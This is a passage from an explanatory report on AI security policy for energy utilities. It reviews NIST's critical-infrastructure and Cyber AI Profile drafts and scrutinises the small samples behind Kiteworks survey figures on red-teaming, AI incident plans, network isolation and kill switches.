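The first covers trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note dated 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) plan to address old equipment, resistance to attack, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once. One of their examples, an optimisation system that alerts supervisors as conditions get worse, resembles the voltage model. In April, the project's web page, NIST's *Concept Note*, invited companies to join a mailing list but offered no draft.

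The second, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft covers uses such as power grids that balance loads with AI. NIST planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments".

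"SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST has been adopting in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026, so the profile is not necessarily about machines smarter than people. The order probably also explains why FERC's audit report used the term for office chatbots.

NIST is also updating two related documents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on AI, with more material on agents, and asked for comments by 18 December. On 9 December, NIST (2026) published a draft successor to the AI Risk Management Framework, on which the infrastructure profile is based.

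### How prepared are energy companies?

Trade articles have repeated the claim that only 9% of energy organisations test their AI with simulated attacks (red-teaming). The figure comes from *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, a report by Kiteworks, which sells data-security products. Kiteworks surveyed 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in the last quarter of 2025. Only 22 of them worked in energy and utilities, so the 9% represents two people.

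Even if those 22 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 29%. That range includes the 24% figure for all sectors, so the survey doesn't show that energy companies test their AI less than others. Similarly, the 14% of energy organisations with a plan for AI incidents represents only three respondents.

Nearly all the organisations surveyed had at least 1,000 employees, which leaves out most small utilities. The results also don't separate AI that affects the grid from AI used for office work.

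Half of the energy respondents in Kiteworks' survey reported access controls on their AI datasets, compared with 35% across all sectors. This contradicts Kiteworks' conclusion that attackers face "essentially undefended" AI across the energy sector. A company can protect a system without testing it against simulated attacks, though it will know less about how well the protection works.

*If AI is compromised, what fails next in critical energy operations?*, a trade press article by Kiteworks manager Perfettibile, gives the survey's 9% figure without mentioning that there were 22 respondents. Perfettibile's *How AI security gaps in energy create high-consequence risks* (2026) adds that 91% of energy organisations lack network isolation for their AI and 73% lack a "kill switch" to stop it quickly. Those percentages match 20 and 16 of the 22 respondents. The article equates a lack of isolation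 with unrestricted network access, but passwords and firewalls can still protect a system that shares a network.

These figures don't show whether utilities follow the December principles, which came out the same quarter Kiteworks ran its survey. FERC's 2026 audits are more independent, but their AI findings cover only access to office tools.

Pendleton and colleagues believe that companies are adopting AI faster than they can protect it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They want companies to add safeguards now, because changing AI systems will cost much more once infrastructure depends on them.
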